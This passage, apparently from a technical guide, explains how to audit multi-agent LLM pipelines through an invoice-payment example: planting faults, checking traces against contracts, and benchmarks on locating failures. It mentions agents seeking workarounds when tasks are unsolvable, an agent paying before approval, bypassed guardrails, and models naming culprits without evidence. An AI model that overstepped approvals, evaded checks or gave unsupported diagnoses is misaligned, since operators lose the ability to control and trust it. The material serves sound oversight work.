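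Anthropic also advises checking that each task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. Several of the 13 invoice cases should end without a payment, so the agents need a working way to stop or escalate. If the lookup times out twice and the test has no one to receive the escalation, the intake agent might look for the supplier's account number somewhere else. A live monitor configured with the test's limits should stop any run that crosses them and alert a person.

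## Planting faults to find gaps in the record

Once the test environment can't reach the bank, the company can cause errors on purpose, a technique called fault injection. Engineers mostly use it to see whether a system survives an error. It can also test the audit record, because the tester knows what went wrong and can check whether the record shows it. In a blind fault drill, one person plants a fault and gives the record to an auditor, who has to work out what happened without being told.

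### Running a blind drill

The tester first chooses a fault, preferably one that raises no error, since the company would probably notice an error anyway. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. When they removed part of a message and the run failed, the system gave no immediate sign of trouble in 76.2% of the cases with complete detection records. When the final handoff of evidence didn't arrive at all, every resulting failure was visible at once.

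Outdated data is also hard to notice. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed agents' tasks with one tool result changed. In one task, five agent setups had to find India's current population, and the tool returned a figure from the 2011 census, labelled with its year. Three of the five presented it as current. On the weakest setup, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no remedy raised the pass rate for outdated data above about 4 in 10.

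For the invoice pipeline, the tester could plant one fault at each kind of boundary:

| Boundary | Planted fault | Sign that it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | the lookup returns only the outdated entry 118 | the register sent two entries and the agent received one |
| Model | the intake agent's reply changes from entry 342 to entry 118 | the model's original reply differs from the one the harness used |
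| Memory | the account number in note 77 changes after the intake agent writes it | the matching agent reads a different number from the one the intake agent wrote |
| Handoff | the approval request loses the date of the register entry | the approval screen shows no date |

A small program between two components makes the change. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, and make tools and models time out or return malformed replies. Developers can add other faults. The invoice drill would need custom faults, because a lookup result with one entry missing is neither late nor malformed.

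If the injector sits after the point where the gateway logs the register's reply, the log will include entry 342 even though the injector removes it before the agent sees it. The record will then make it look as if the agent ignored the entry. The same would happen if the harness cut the reply short. This arrangement is worth testing on purpose, but a tester who sets it up by accident will misread the result.

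The tester must then confirm that the fault fired. Of the 16,200 faults Zhou and colleagues scheduled in their main experiment, 318 never took effect because the run ended before it reached the chosen point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input and looked for a specific sign, such as three identical calls for a planted loop. If the sign was missing, they repaired the injector instead of dropping the case, because dropping cases would have left mainly the easy ones. Some signs were still weak. A delay of about 15 seconds between two agents changed the measured time by between −3 and +26 seconds, because the agents' own work varied so much.

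A fault can also fire without changing the outcome. *VERSE* (2026) planted 3,868 single faults in successful runs, and only 35.7% of them made the run fail. The failure rate ranged from 0.4% for cutting the model's context short to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop. The drill should still include harmless faults, because the auditor should be able to see that the lookup lost an entry even if the payment happens to be right.

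Before handing over the record, the tester has to remove anything that labels the planted faults, including file and folder names that identify them. The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues marks each affected span as faulty and names the type of fault. These marks help a developer but would spoil a blind drill, so the tester should move them to a separate file. Clean runs should pass through the same injector with its faults switched off, so that signs of the injector don't show which runs are faulty. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) has a "null" setting that does this.

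The auditor should receive some of these clean runs, or they'll know that every record contains a fault. They also need permission to answer "can't tell". For each record, they name the step where the trouble began and the entries that support their answer. If they can't tell, they name the field they would need to decide.

They may be wrong about that field. The tester can check by keeping a complete recording of every run and hiding fields from the auditor. If one auditor fails without the lookup result and a second auditor succeeds with it, the lookup result probably made the difference. The same result across several pairs of auditors would be more convincing. The tester can also use these recordings to test several record formats without running the agents again.

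### Contracts that a computer can check

People can read only so many records. A computer can check thousands if the company writes its rules as trace contracts, which a program can test against one step or a whole trace. The framework by Paduraru and colleagues stores each run as a Message-Action Trace, in which the record of step *t* is

*rₜ* = ⟨*t*, *iₜ*, role(*iₜ*), *ŝₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ₊₁*, provₜ, *Iₜ*, verdictₜ⟩

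Here *iₜ* is the agent that acted, *ŝₜ* a filtered summary of the system's state, *aₜ* the action and *oₜ₊₁* its result. The provenance links, provₜ, can show, for example, that an account number came from register entry 118. *Iₜ* lists the contracts that apply to this kind of action. The verdict records which contracts the step broke, how serious the breach is and how the system responded.

A step contract looks at one such record, and a trace contract looks at the run so far or the finished run. Two contracts for the invoice pipeline could be:

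- **Step contract:** whenever the intake agent selects a register entry, the status of that entry is "current".
- **Trace contract:** whenever the payment agent pays more than €10,000, a person has approved the same invoice, amount and account within the previous *h* steps.

The second contract adapts one of the framework's templates, which requires verification shortly before any action with side effects. Run 2291 satisfies this contract even with *h* = 1, because the approval is entry 7 and the payment is entry 8. The run breaks the first contract at entry 3, where the intake agent selected entry 118.

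The framework reports the first step that breaks a contract, but the error may have started earlier. If the company checked the entry's status only at payment, the first violation would be entry 8, five steps after the mistake. The contracts also return only true or false, so the software might count a missing status as a pass. The company should add a third result, "undecidable", for records with no status field.

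Paduraru and colleagues also propose searching for the smallest disturbance that breaks a trace contract. With *δ* again standing for the disturbances in a run, the search looks for

*δ\** = the *δ* with the lowest cost(*δ*) for which at least one trace contract fails

The cost of each disturbance is

*c*₁ · (tokens changed) + *c*₂ · (faults forced at a boundary) + *c*₃ · (size of the change to a reply)

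The company chooses the weights and a maximum weighted total. A program can then try disturbances at random, build on the most promising ones, or learn from earlier attempts.

For the invoice, the selection rule needs a version for the whole run, such as "no step selects an outdated entry". Suppose the weights are 0.01, 1 and 2, and three disturbances each lead the intake agent to select entry 118 (all values are invented):

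| Disturbance | Tokens changed | Faults forced | Size of change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List entry 118 first | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Hide entry 342 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Add a false notice to the invoice | 300 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The search would return the first one, and the company would learn that the order of a list is enough to misdirect a payment. That is more worrying than a weakness that requires an elaborate forgery to exploit. But the ranking depends on the weights, and a low score doesn't mean that a disturbance is common. Each candidate also needs several runs, like the other test cases, and the search covers only rules that somebody has written down.

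If a fault occurs at step *t*, the framework's containment rule requires the system to detect and record it at some step *t′* between *t* and *t* + *w*, then act on it between *t′* and *t′* + *w′*. The system can act by retrying, using another service or asking a person. The final output must also satisfy the contracts.

Suppose *w* is 2 and *w′* is 1, and the outdated entry arrives with the lookup at entry 2. Some component has to flag it by entry 4, and the system has to respond within one further step. In run 2291 nothing flags it, so containment fails. If the approver had noticed the old date at entry 7 and refused, the payment would have been stopped, but too late to satisfy this rule. A company that cares only about stopping the payment could set *w* to 5.

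A run also fails the containment rule if an agent avoids the planted fault without recording it. For example, the run fails if the intake agent correctly selects entry 342 but doesn't record that entry 118 is outdated, even though nothing went wrong. This is reasonable when testing a record, but it would make the containment rate a poor measure of how often the company loses money.

The framework has not yet been studied empirically, so nobody knows how many real failures its contracts would catch or how long a useful search takes.

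### Knowing that a run failed and knowing where

The closest published test to the invoice fault is in *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026). Each simulated workflow has to update a particular ticket, document or order, which it finds through a reference in a registry, much as the pipeline finds an account through a register entry. In a faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component follows the reference and successfully updates that record. Only a final check detects the mismatch.

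The benchmark has 312 traces, of which 96 are clean and 216 are faulty. The faulty traces form 108 pairs, and the two traces in each pair differ only in where the wrong selection occurs. Five models had to detect whether each trace contained a fault and identify the step where it began.

With full traces, all five models detected nearly every fault and raised few false alarms (detection F1 of at least 99.3%). Finding the step where a fault began was harder. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named the correct step in 97.2% of faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%.

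Zhu and Pu then showed the models only the generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry or OpenInference. Detection F1 stayed at 99.5% or more, but no model found the fault's origin in more than 0.5% of runs. In about 99% of answers, the models named the symptom, which was the update to the wrong record. The researchers deliberately used a narrow set of fields, and a company can record more, so these results don't cover everything those formats can hold.

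The high detection scores also need careful interpretation, because every faulty run ended in a failed check, which gave the models evidence that something was wrong. The €12,400 payment had no such check, so an auditor reading its record might not suspect a fault.

To find out which fields mattered, Zhu and Pu removed them in groups from 216 of the traces:

| What the models saw | Correct origin step, range over five models |
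|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% to 100% |
| Everything except decision content (the selected reference) | 0% |
| Everything except provenance (what each reference pointed to) | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs, results and state changes | 81.2% to 100% |
| Only identity, decision content, provenance and the final check's values | 86.1% to 100% |
| The same without identity (who acted and what kind of step it was) | 5.6% to 61.8% |
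| Only tool data, the final check's values and the run's status | 0% |

Four of the models did as well or better without the tool data, so a longer record can distract an auditor. The fields the models needed correspond to entry 3 of the invoice run, which shows that the intake agent acted, that it selected entry 118, and that entry 118 led to the old account.

The models found no origins without the decision content, partly because of the test's design. Without that content, the two records in each pair are identical, so even a perfect auditor could only guess between two origins and would be right about half the time. The models did worse than chance because 98.1% of their answers named the later step that followed the reference. In a small pilot with a different fault, where a component accepted evidence without reconciling it, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of 25 origins with the decision content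 and none without it.

### Two faults with the same record

Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models abstain when they can't tell where a fault began. In 72 pairs, they hid fields until the model saw exactly the same bytes for both members of each pair, although the faults had begun in different places. Abstaining is then the only right answer. Naming an origin counts as wrong even if it happens to be correct, because nothing in the record supports it.

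When the identical records were sparse, no model named an origin. When they contained a lot of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. The models had instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. A stronger instruction, to rule out the alternatives first, reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but left the other two at 100%. It also increased how often GPT-5.6 Sol abstained when the record did contain the answer, from 24.3% to 34.0% of cases.

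A company that uses a model as its auditor should therefore include such pairs in the drill, because a model that names a culprit when the record can't identify one would do the same with the company's real records.

A tester can check a record for gaps without an auditor. The tester plants two faults with different origins, removes the run numbers and times from the resulting records, and compares them with ordinary software. If the records match, nobody can use them to tell which fault occurred. Agents vary their wording between runs, so the tester should replay stored model replies or compare only the structured fields.

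The benchmark's main limitation is that it is synthetic. Nearly all its faults are wrong references from one generator, and each faulty run contains exactly one fault. The models also received a list of the fault's possible origins. The results show which information an auditor needs for this kind of fault, but not how often an auditor would succeed on a company's own failures.

### Ten faults in five applications

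AgentChaosBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier, plants faults in five working applications, which answer database questions, write books, produce social media posts, build web pages and assess job applicants. Each application ran 11 times on each of five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 traces. The faults include failed and slow tools, corrupted results, calls to the wrong tool or agent, and bypassed guardrails (checks meant to block forbidden actions).

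Five models each read one trace at a time and ranked the possible faults. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, put the right type of fault first in 24.8% of faulty runs. The other four, all small Qwen models, did so in 13.6% to 19.2%, and random guessing would give about 9%. DeepSeek-v4-pro got both the type and the responsible component right in 22% of the runs where a location applied.

Results varied widely by fault, which the average does not show. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the correct fault in its first three guesses in 24 of 25 cases with a failed tool, but in 1 of 25 with a bypassed guardrail. The failed tool left an error in the trace. The models usually classified runs with a bypassed guardrail as normal, because the trace showed only that the guardrail had passed the request.

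Giving the models a clean run on the same input helped them find some faults. The share of faults that the largest Qwen model included in its first three guesses rose by 55 percentage points for oversized inputs and 35 for slow tools. The clean run didn't help with bypassed guardrails, where the change ranged from −5 points to zero. The reported comparison covers only three of the small models, so a stronger model might do better.

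The researchers explain that the guardrail also passes harmless inputs in the clean run, so the two traces look alike. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own check, which requires each bypass to let through a request that breaks a policy. If the guardrail would have passed the request anyway, forcing it to pass changed nothing, and the models had little to find.

In the invoice pipeline, better fields in the record can solve a version of this problem. Suppose a tester forces the check "approval above €10,000" to pass when nobody has approved the invoice. A record with only the result "passed" looks normal. If the record also includes the values the software tested, the auditor can repeat the check and see that it should have failed.

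Half the traces in AgentChaosBench were longer than about 108,000 tokens, and the largest had about 638,000. Zhang and colleagues reduced each span to one line with its type, duration, size and a short preview. DeepSeek-v4-pro did about as well with these summaries as with the full traces, and the cost for the whole set fell from $16.45 to $1.91. But a short preview could easily cut off the second supplier entry. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, 48% of its first guesses changed, so a company should run a model auditor several times before blaming the record for a wrong answer.

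### The outdated supplier in a thin and a full record

Three of the faults from the first table can send the €12,400 to the old account: the lookup returns only entry 118, the intake agent selects entry 118 from a list of two, or the account number in note 77 changes after the agent writes it. Suppose the thin record contains the tool names, their status, the approval and the payment. The full record has the fields of the worked entries for run 2291. An auditor would see the following:

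| Planted fault | Thin record | Full record | Field that makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup returns only entry 118 | lookup succeeded, invoice approved, €12,400 paid to account ending 7741 | the agent received one entry and selected it | input as received |
| Agent selects entry 118 from two | the same | the agent received both entries and selected the outdated one | options and selection |
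| Note 77 changes after writing | the same | the agent selected entry 342 and wrote the current account, but the matching agent read another | text and version of the note at each write and read |

With the thin record, the right answer in all three cases is "can't tell". An auditor who knows that the money went to an old account might still blame the intake agent, and would be right in one case out of three. The people responsible also differ, and only the third fault involves whoever can edit the shared memory.

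Even the full record leaves questions open. In the first case, it doesn't show whether the register failed to send entry 342 or something removed it on the way, so the auditor needs the register's own log. In the third case, the changed note has a new version number, and the auditor can place the fault between entries 4 and 5. But if the change bypassed the harness, no entry identifies who made it. The company could fix this by making the memory store itself log every write.

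The fourth fault, the missing date on the approval request, doesn't misdirect a payment on its own. If the tester plants it together with the outdated entry, the thin record shows a normal approval, and only the full record shows that the approver never saw the date. Such combinations are worth a few separate runs. In *VERSE*, two faults together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault alone.

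### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault can leave clues that a natural one wouldn't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a collection of runs whose makers had planted errors by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step. In 310 of one agent's 311 runs, the written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, so someone could have found nearly all of its errors by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading the text. A second agent's reasoning continued to the end, but a simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time found 95.2% of its errors.

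The same kind of program did much worse on natural failures. In a benchmark that mixes both kinds, it found 65.7% of the planted failures and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read all the steps so far, found 48.1% of the planted failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures in that benchmark were planted and most of the failures on agentic tasks were natural.

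Training on planted faults can make this worse. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the first collection, which then found at least 99.7% of the errors. When they added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with at most 9 for untrained models. A human auditor who does the same drill every month could similarly learn the tester's habits instead of how to read the record.

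Success on planted faults is also weak evidence of success on natural ones. The five models that found up to 97.2% of the origins in TelemetrySuffBench found only 9.6% to 24.3% of the decisive steps in 218 natural failures. The natural failures came from different systems, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planting alone. Planted faults that avoid such problems are hard to make. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, couldn't show that their planted faults met the five conditions they had set for using them as evidence.

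These problems matter more when a drill succeeds than when it fails. If the auditor finds the fault, the record may be good, or the planted fault may have been too easy to spot. If two planted faults leave identical records, the record can't distinguish them, however artificial they were. The company still has to judge whether both faults could happen in practice, since a record doesn't need to distinguish causes that never occur.

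The tester can make planted faults more natural by changing the agent's surroundings rather than the agent. They can put an outdated entry first in the test copy of the register and wait for the intake agent to select it by mistake, instead of telling the agent to select entry 118 or altering its reply. This takes more runs because the agent will sometimes choose correctly, but when it chooses wrongly, its reasoning and later steps will be those of a real error. Old supplier complaints and real duplicates in the register are good sources of such cases.

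## How well auditors find failures from the record

A record that contains the cause of a failure is useful only if the auditor can find it. Researchers call this task failure attribution. The auditor reads the record of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Benchmarks score the two answers separately because an agent may act many times in one run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. In the invoice run, the intake agent produced the first four entries. An auditor who blamed entry 4, the note to shared memory, would name the right agent but the wrong step. Repairing the note would not fix the failure, because the note correctly copied a bad selection.

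### Which step counts as decisive

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step in a failed run as a decisive error if the run succeeds when the system is rerun from that step with a correct action and everything before it unchanged. Several steps can meet this definition (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). In the invoice run, the selection at entry 3 and the approval at entry 7 both do. *ReCast* takes the earliest such step, which here is entry 3.

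Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark is called TraceElephant, instead look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

*t\** = the smallest *t* for which every possible continuation of the run fails

Read literally, this definition would make a very late step the decisive one, since the payment agent could always have held the payment. The labelling rule is more practical. If a later component has the explicit job of catching an error, the decisive step is the one where that component misses it. Here, that would be entry 7 if the company had told the approver to check the date of the register entry, and entry 3 if it hadn't. The workflow map therefore has to state the approver's duties before anyone can use this definition.

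Some projects allow more than one answer per run. TRAIL, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues describe, marks every identified error, 841 in 148 traces. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents and steps per run. This format seems better for an audit, because a single answer leaves out either the selection or the missed check.

### From Who&When to late 2026

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark, built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failed runs labeled by human experts. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of the runs and the right step in 14.2%. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not usefully better.

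MAST, a catalogue of failures from the same year, distinguishes 14 failure modes across more than 1,600 traces and found breakdowns in coordination and system design to be as harmful as the errors of individual models, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Its labels apply to whole runs, so a company can use them to identify what kind of problem it has but not which step to inspect. AgentRx (2026) tries to identify the step. It has 170 failed traces with human labels and, according to Zhao and colleagues, diagnoses them by checking constraints, much as trace contracts do.

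By October 2026 the best scores on Who&When were about three times those of 2025. Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, doesn't ask a model for a written diagnosis. An open-weight model reads the trace, ReCast takes the model's internal activations at each step, and a small trained network scores how likely each step is to be the root cause. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the traces step by step without special training:

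| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | GPT-5.6 Luna, correct step | ReCast, correct step | ReCast trained on the same benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 124 | 32.0% | 45.4% | no |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 58 | 19.0% | 33.3% | no |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 29.4% | 35.7% | no |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 90 | 15.9% | 27.0% | no |
| AFTraj-2K | 163 | 54.4% | 84.1% | yes |
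| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | 63.6% | 91.4% | yes |

Results on a company's own failures would be closer to those in the first four rows, unless it has hundreds of labelled failures to train on. Training explains only part of the gap, since the untrained model also did twice as well on *Who&When Pro* as on the original *Who&When*. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed the opening of a successful run exactly and then injected a failure, and planted failures can be easier to spot. Its runs also seem to be shorter, because a random guess was right 26% of the time, compared with 16% in the first row.

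Published scores in this field are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild four methods that had no runnable code, including *AgenTracer* (2026), and couldn't match the reported numbers. In *StepFinder* (2026), Zhu, Wu and colleagues report beating methods based on language models on Who&When with 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. When Jin and colleagues retrained StepFinder on their own data, it found 22.9% of the steps on the automatically generated part, fewer than any of three ordinary models that read the traces step by step.

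### How much the full trace adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, nobody could reliably attribute the failure from such logs. To measure the effect, they took the 220 failed runs of their own benchmark and removed parts of the record. The auditor was GPT-4o, an older model, in a program that let it open individual steps:

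| What the auditor could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (the agents' setup and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces give a gain of up to 76% relative to the output-only version of the same runs. The rounded figures give 76.5% (0.30 ÷ 0.17 = 1.765). The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more failures out of 220. The paper also calls this a 76% drop when information is missing, but falling from 30% to 17% is a drop of 43%. Even with full traces, this auditor missed the step in seven out of ten failures.

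The inputs mattered more than the metadata for finding the step where the failure occurred. This fits the invoice case, where an auditor who can't see the intake agent's input can't tell whether the agent ignored the current supplier entry or never received it.

These figures also apply only when the auditor knows what the right result would have been. Without that reference, the share of correct steps fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. An investigator who has the supplier's complaint knows the right result, but someone reviewing ordinary payments does not.

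Early errors were the hardest to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, where a central agent plans the work. The auditor found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. An early mistake may look reasonable until something fails much later, as the selection at entry 3 did.

### Before, during and after a run

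A low score can come from a poor record or a poor auditor, and the score alone doesn't show which. Zhao and colleagues built CatchBench to separate the evidence from the method. It tests auditors on what exists before a run, on a partial trace during it, and on the complete trace afterwards:

| Evidence | Question | A leading result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the task and the permitted tools (1,187 configurations) | Which permissions does the task not need? | F1 0.695 | 0.601 for flagging every permission |
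| During: the first quarter of the trace (376 coding runs) | Will the run fail? | ROC-AUC 0.813 | 0.483 at random |
| During: the first quarter of the trace (660 customer-service runs) | Will the run fail? | ROC-AUC 0.642 | 0.498 at random |
| After: the complete trace (126 failures from Who&When) | Which step broke the run? | 45.2% correct | 11.9% at random |

**Before a run**, an auditor can question the intake agent's permission to edit the register but can't know which supplier entry it will select. The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of warnings that are right, with recall *R*, the share of unneeded permissions that the auditor finds:

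F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Flagging every permission as unneeded gives perfect recall, but only 43% were unneeded, so precision is 0.43 and F1 is 0.601. A scanner with keyword rules reached an F1 of 0.654, and a model judge reached 0.695. On the configurations that both could assess, the judge's F1 was 0.048 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.074. About four in ten of the judge's warnings were wrong, so somebody has to review them before removing a permission.

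A bug in the researchers' software would have lowered the judge's score to 0.659 if they hadn't found it. The software discarded five of the judge's replies over small spelling differences and counted them as though the judge had flagged nothing. One of those replies covered a server with 622 permissions. The corrected software treats an unreadable reply as an abstention, which is also the right rule for a company that scores its own auditors.

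**During a run**, the results on coding tasks may be less useful than they look, because a model that saw only the size of the partial trace reached 0.794. Failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter, and the first quarter of a short run is also short. The size of that quarter therefore reveals how long the whole run will be, which nobody knows while it is still going. On customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trace.

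The same problem affects an earlier result. Zhao's GRADE study found that dependency edges helped most on these coding runs, where they raised ROC-AUC by 0.142. The comparison model used a straight-line relation between a run's length and its chance of failure. With a curved relation, the gain became a loss of 0.010. The smaller gain on customer-service runs stayed at about 0.045.

After a run, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 57 of the 126 failures (45%). Its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 45% to 50% in later tests, so newer models improved the result only slightly, if at all. Asking the model to go through the trace step by step, or to repeatedly halve the section it was searching, rarely helped.

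### Data that gives the answer away

CatchBench draws its configurations from six sources, and in one of them the order of the tools reveals which are unneeded. All 340 configurations from that source put the tool the user needs at the top of the list, followed by the tools an attacker would want. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, finds all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms. The model judge's F1 of 0.990 on this source is therefore weak evidence that it can tell which tools are unneeded. On two other sources, the same rule scores only 0.446 and 0.106.

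Zhao and colleagues count only two of the six sources as real evidence about the methods, and the models that produced the labels agreed least on those two. A company's own tests can also be poor evidence of how well an auditor finds failures. If the test register always lists the outdated supplier entry first, an auditor can score perfectly by blaming whoever selected the first entry.

The planted faults in CatchBench had a similar flaw. The researchers required each fault to match a documented kind of failure, leave no trivial clue, keep the run otherwise similar to clean ones, have a label that doesn't depend on any detector, and convince a human reviewer. They began with successful coding runs, in which each use of a file was linked to the most recent earlier use of that file. They planted outdated reads by redirecting a link to an older use, and unsupported steps by deleting a link.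 Both changes broke a pattern that always held in clean runs, and a simple check for that pattern identified all 188 planted faults with no false alarms on 188 clean runs.

Zhao and colleagues tried again with customer-service runs, this time changing a value that the agent passed to a tool. They could insert an outdated value in only 16 places, in 6 of the 660 runs, which was too few for a test. They could insert unsupported values in many more places, and none of six simple checks detected them. But they had shown for only three of the checks that the check would react if a clue existed, so the other three results don't show that clues were absent. No human reviewer had confirmed either set of faults. They therefore publish these results only to show how the checks behave, and don't count them as evidence of how well auditors work.

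### Human reviewers

The labels that these benchmarks treat as correct come from people, who don't always agree. Three experienced developers labelled the failures in TraceElephant. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement. The researchers asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs, explain why, and describe what the agent should have done. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. The researchers keep all the answers and rank the steps by how many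 experts marked each one.

They also argue that models look worse than they are because most benchmarks accept only one answer. In their tests, models that made several attempts found many of the experts' different answers, although more attempts also give a model more chances to match an expert. Results on TelemetrySuffBench lend the argument some support, since the best models found nearly every origin when the fault had one definite source and the record showed it. Low scores on Who&When probably reflect ambiguous labels and missing inputs as well as weak auditors. A company's workflow map can reduce the ambiguity by showing reviewers what the approver was supposed to check.

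Reading time limits how many runs people can review. A typical trace in AgentChaosBench is very roughly 80,000 words long, which would take more than five hours to read at 250 words a minute, and logs are slower to read than prose.

Search tools have helped only modestly so far. Chen and colleagues' auditing program could list all outputs and then open the full input and output of any step. It found the decisive step in 30.3% of failures, compared with 28.1% when the model read the whole trace at once. Shortening the trace saves more time but can remove the evidence. CatchBench capped each step at 1,500 characters, which shortened 268 of the 1,099 steps across 108 of the 126 runs. A summary should therefore link to the full entry, and a reviewer should open that entry before relying on the summary.

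A ranked shortlist of steps may be the most practical aid for reviewers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra put the decisive step among their first three choices in 76% to 79% of CatchBench's failures, so a reviewer would still have to look beyond the list in more than a fifth of cases. Half of those runs have about ten steps or fewer, where a shortlist saves little work, but it would save more on long traces.

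### When a diagnosis is a lead and when it is a finding

A model's diagnosis should start as a suggestion of where to look. The best general models are wrong about the step in roughly half of natural failures, and asking again doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. When Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 twice on the 126 failures, it named the same step both times in 117 of them but was right in only 57 on each run, so it gave the same wrong answer twice for at least 60 failures. ReCast gives even less to check because it returns a score for each step without a reason.

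A lead is enough to justify a minor, reversible action, such as holding further payments to the supplier. Blaming an employee or redesigning the pipeline requires a finding. For a lead to become a finding, the model must cite the entries it relied on, and a person or an ordinary program must confirm that those entries match the model's description. The record must also rule out the other plausible origins. To establish why an agent made a choice, the auditor must also replay the run repeatedly with one input changed.

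For the invoice, the same model could produce statements of both kinds:

| Model's statement | What the auditor checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent selected a superseded entry although it had received the current one | entry 3 shows both supplier entries, their status and the selection | finding |
| It selected entry 118 because that entry came first | replays with the order changed | lead until the replays support it |
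| The approver should have stopped the payment | the duties in the workflow map and what the approval screen showed | finding only if checking the date was the approver's job |
| The intake agent caused the error (from a log that shows only "supplier lookup, success") | the log fits several origins | lead, with the origin undecidable from this log |

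## Scoring the record and deciding on rollout

After the simulated runs and planted faults, the company has to decide whether the pipeline may pay real suppliers. The drills produce a list of gaps, which is hard to compare across versions of the pipeline. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose scores for each of the five questions an audit has to answer.

### The measures

The scores compare what happened in a run with what someone could recover from the record. The company has to decide which actions are relevant, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs, and the scores count only those.

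| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Action coverage | relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions |
| Record fidelity | average share of required fields that survive, over the actions with an entry |
| Lifecycle coverage | visible phases ÷ all phases |
| Gap size | number of steps (or amount of time) in the phases that aren't visible |
| Decidable rules | rules with a verdict of kept or broken ÷ all rules |
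| Attribution completeness | relevant actions with a full responsibility chain ÷ all relevant actions |
| Integrity level | 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only storage, 2 for a hash chain, 3 for signatures |

Written out, record fidelity is

RF = (1/|*C*|) · Σ |*F*(*s*) ∩ *R*(*s*)| / |*F*(*s*)|

where *C* is the set of actions with an entry, *F*(*s*) contains the fields needed to reconstruct action *s*, and *R*(*s*) contains the fields that the record preserves. A log that shows only that each relevant action took place, without the arguments, output, caller or approval, scores 1 on coverage but very low on fidelity.

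A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of the same kind. It is visible only if the record shows that it happened and what it was. Gap size is a separate measure because one missing phase may contain one step or a thousand.

### Scores for one invoice run

Suppose a tester runs the case with a €12,400 invoice and two supplier entries, and the intake agent selects the outdated one. The payment agent finds the note in shared memory and tries to pay before the approver has answered. The gateway blocks the call. The approver then approves the payment, and the second attempt succeeds.

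Each action needs five fields: who acted and with what authority, the time, the input, the choice or arguments, and the result. The results could look like this (the values are invented):

| Relevant action | Phase | Fields | Missing | Full chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk starts the batch | intake | 5 | nothing | yes |
| 2. Intake agent reads the invoice | intake | 5 | nothing | yes |
| 3. Intake agent looks up the supplier | intake | 4 | result | yes |
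| 4. Intake agent selects an entry | intake | 2 | input, choice, result | yes |
| 5. Intake agent writes the note | intake | 4 | text of the note | yes |
| 6. Matching agent checks the order | checks | 4 | input | yes |
| 7. Routing agent sends the invoice to the approver | checks | 5 | nothing | no |
| 8. Payment agent tries to pay | blocked payment | no entry | everything | no |
| 9. Approver approves | approval | 3 | approver's name and limit, approval screen | no |
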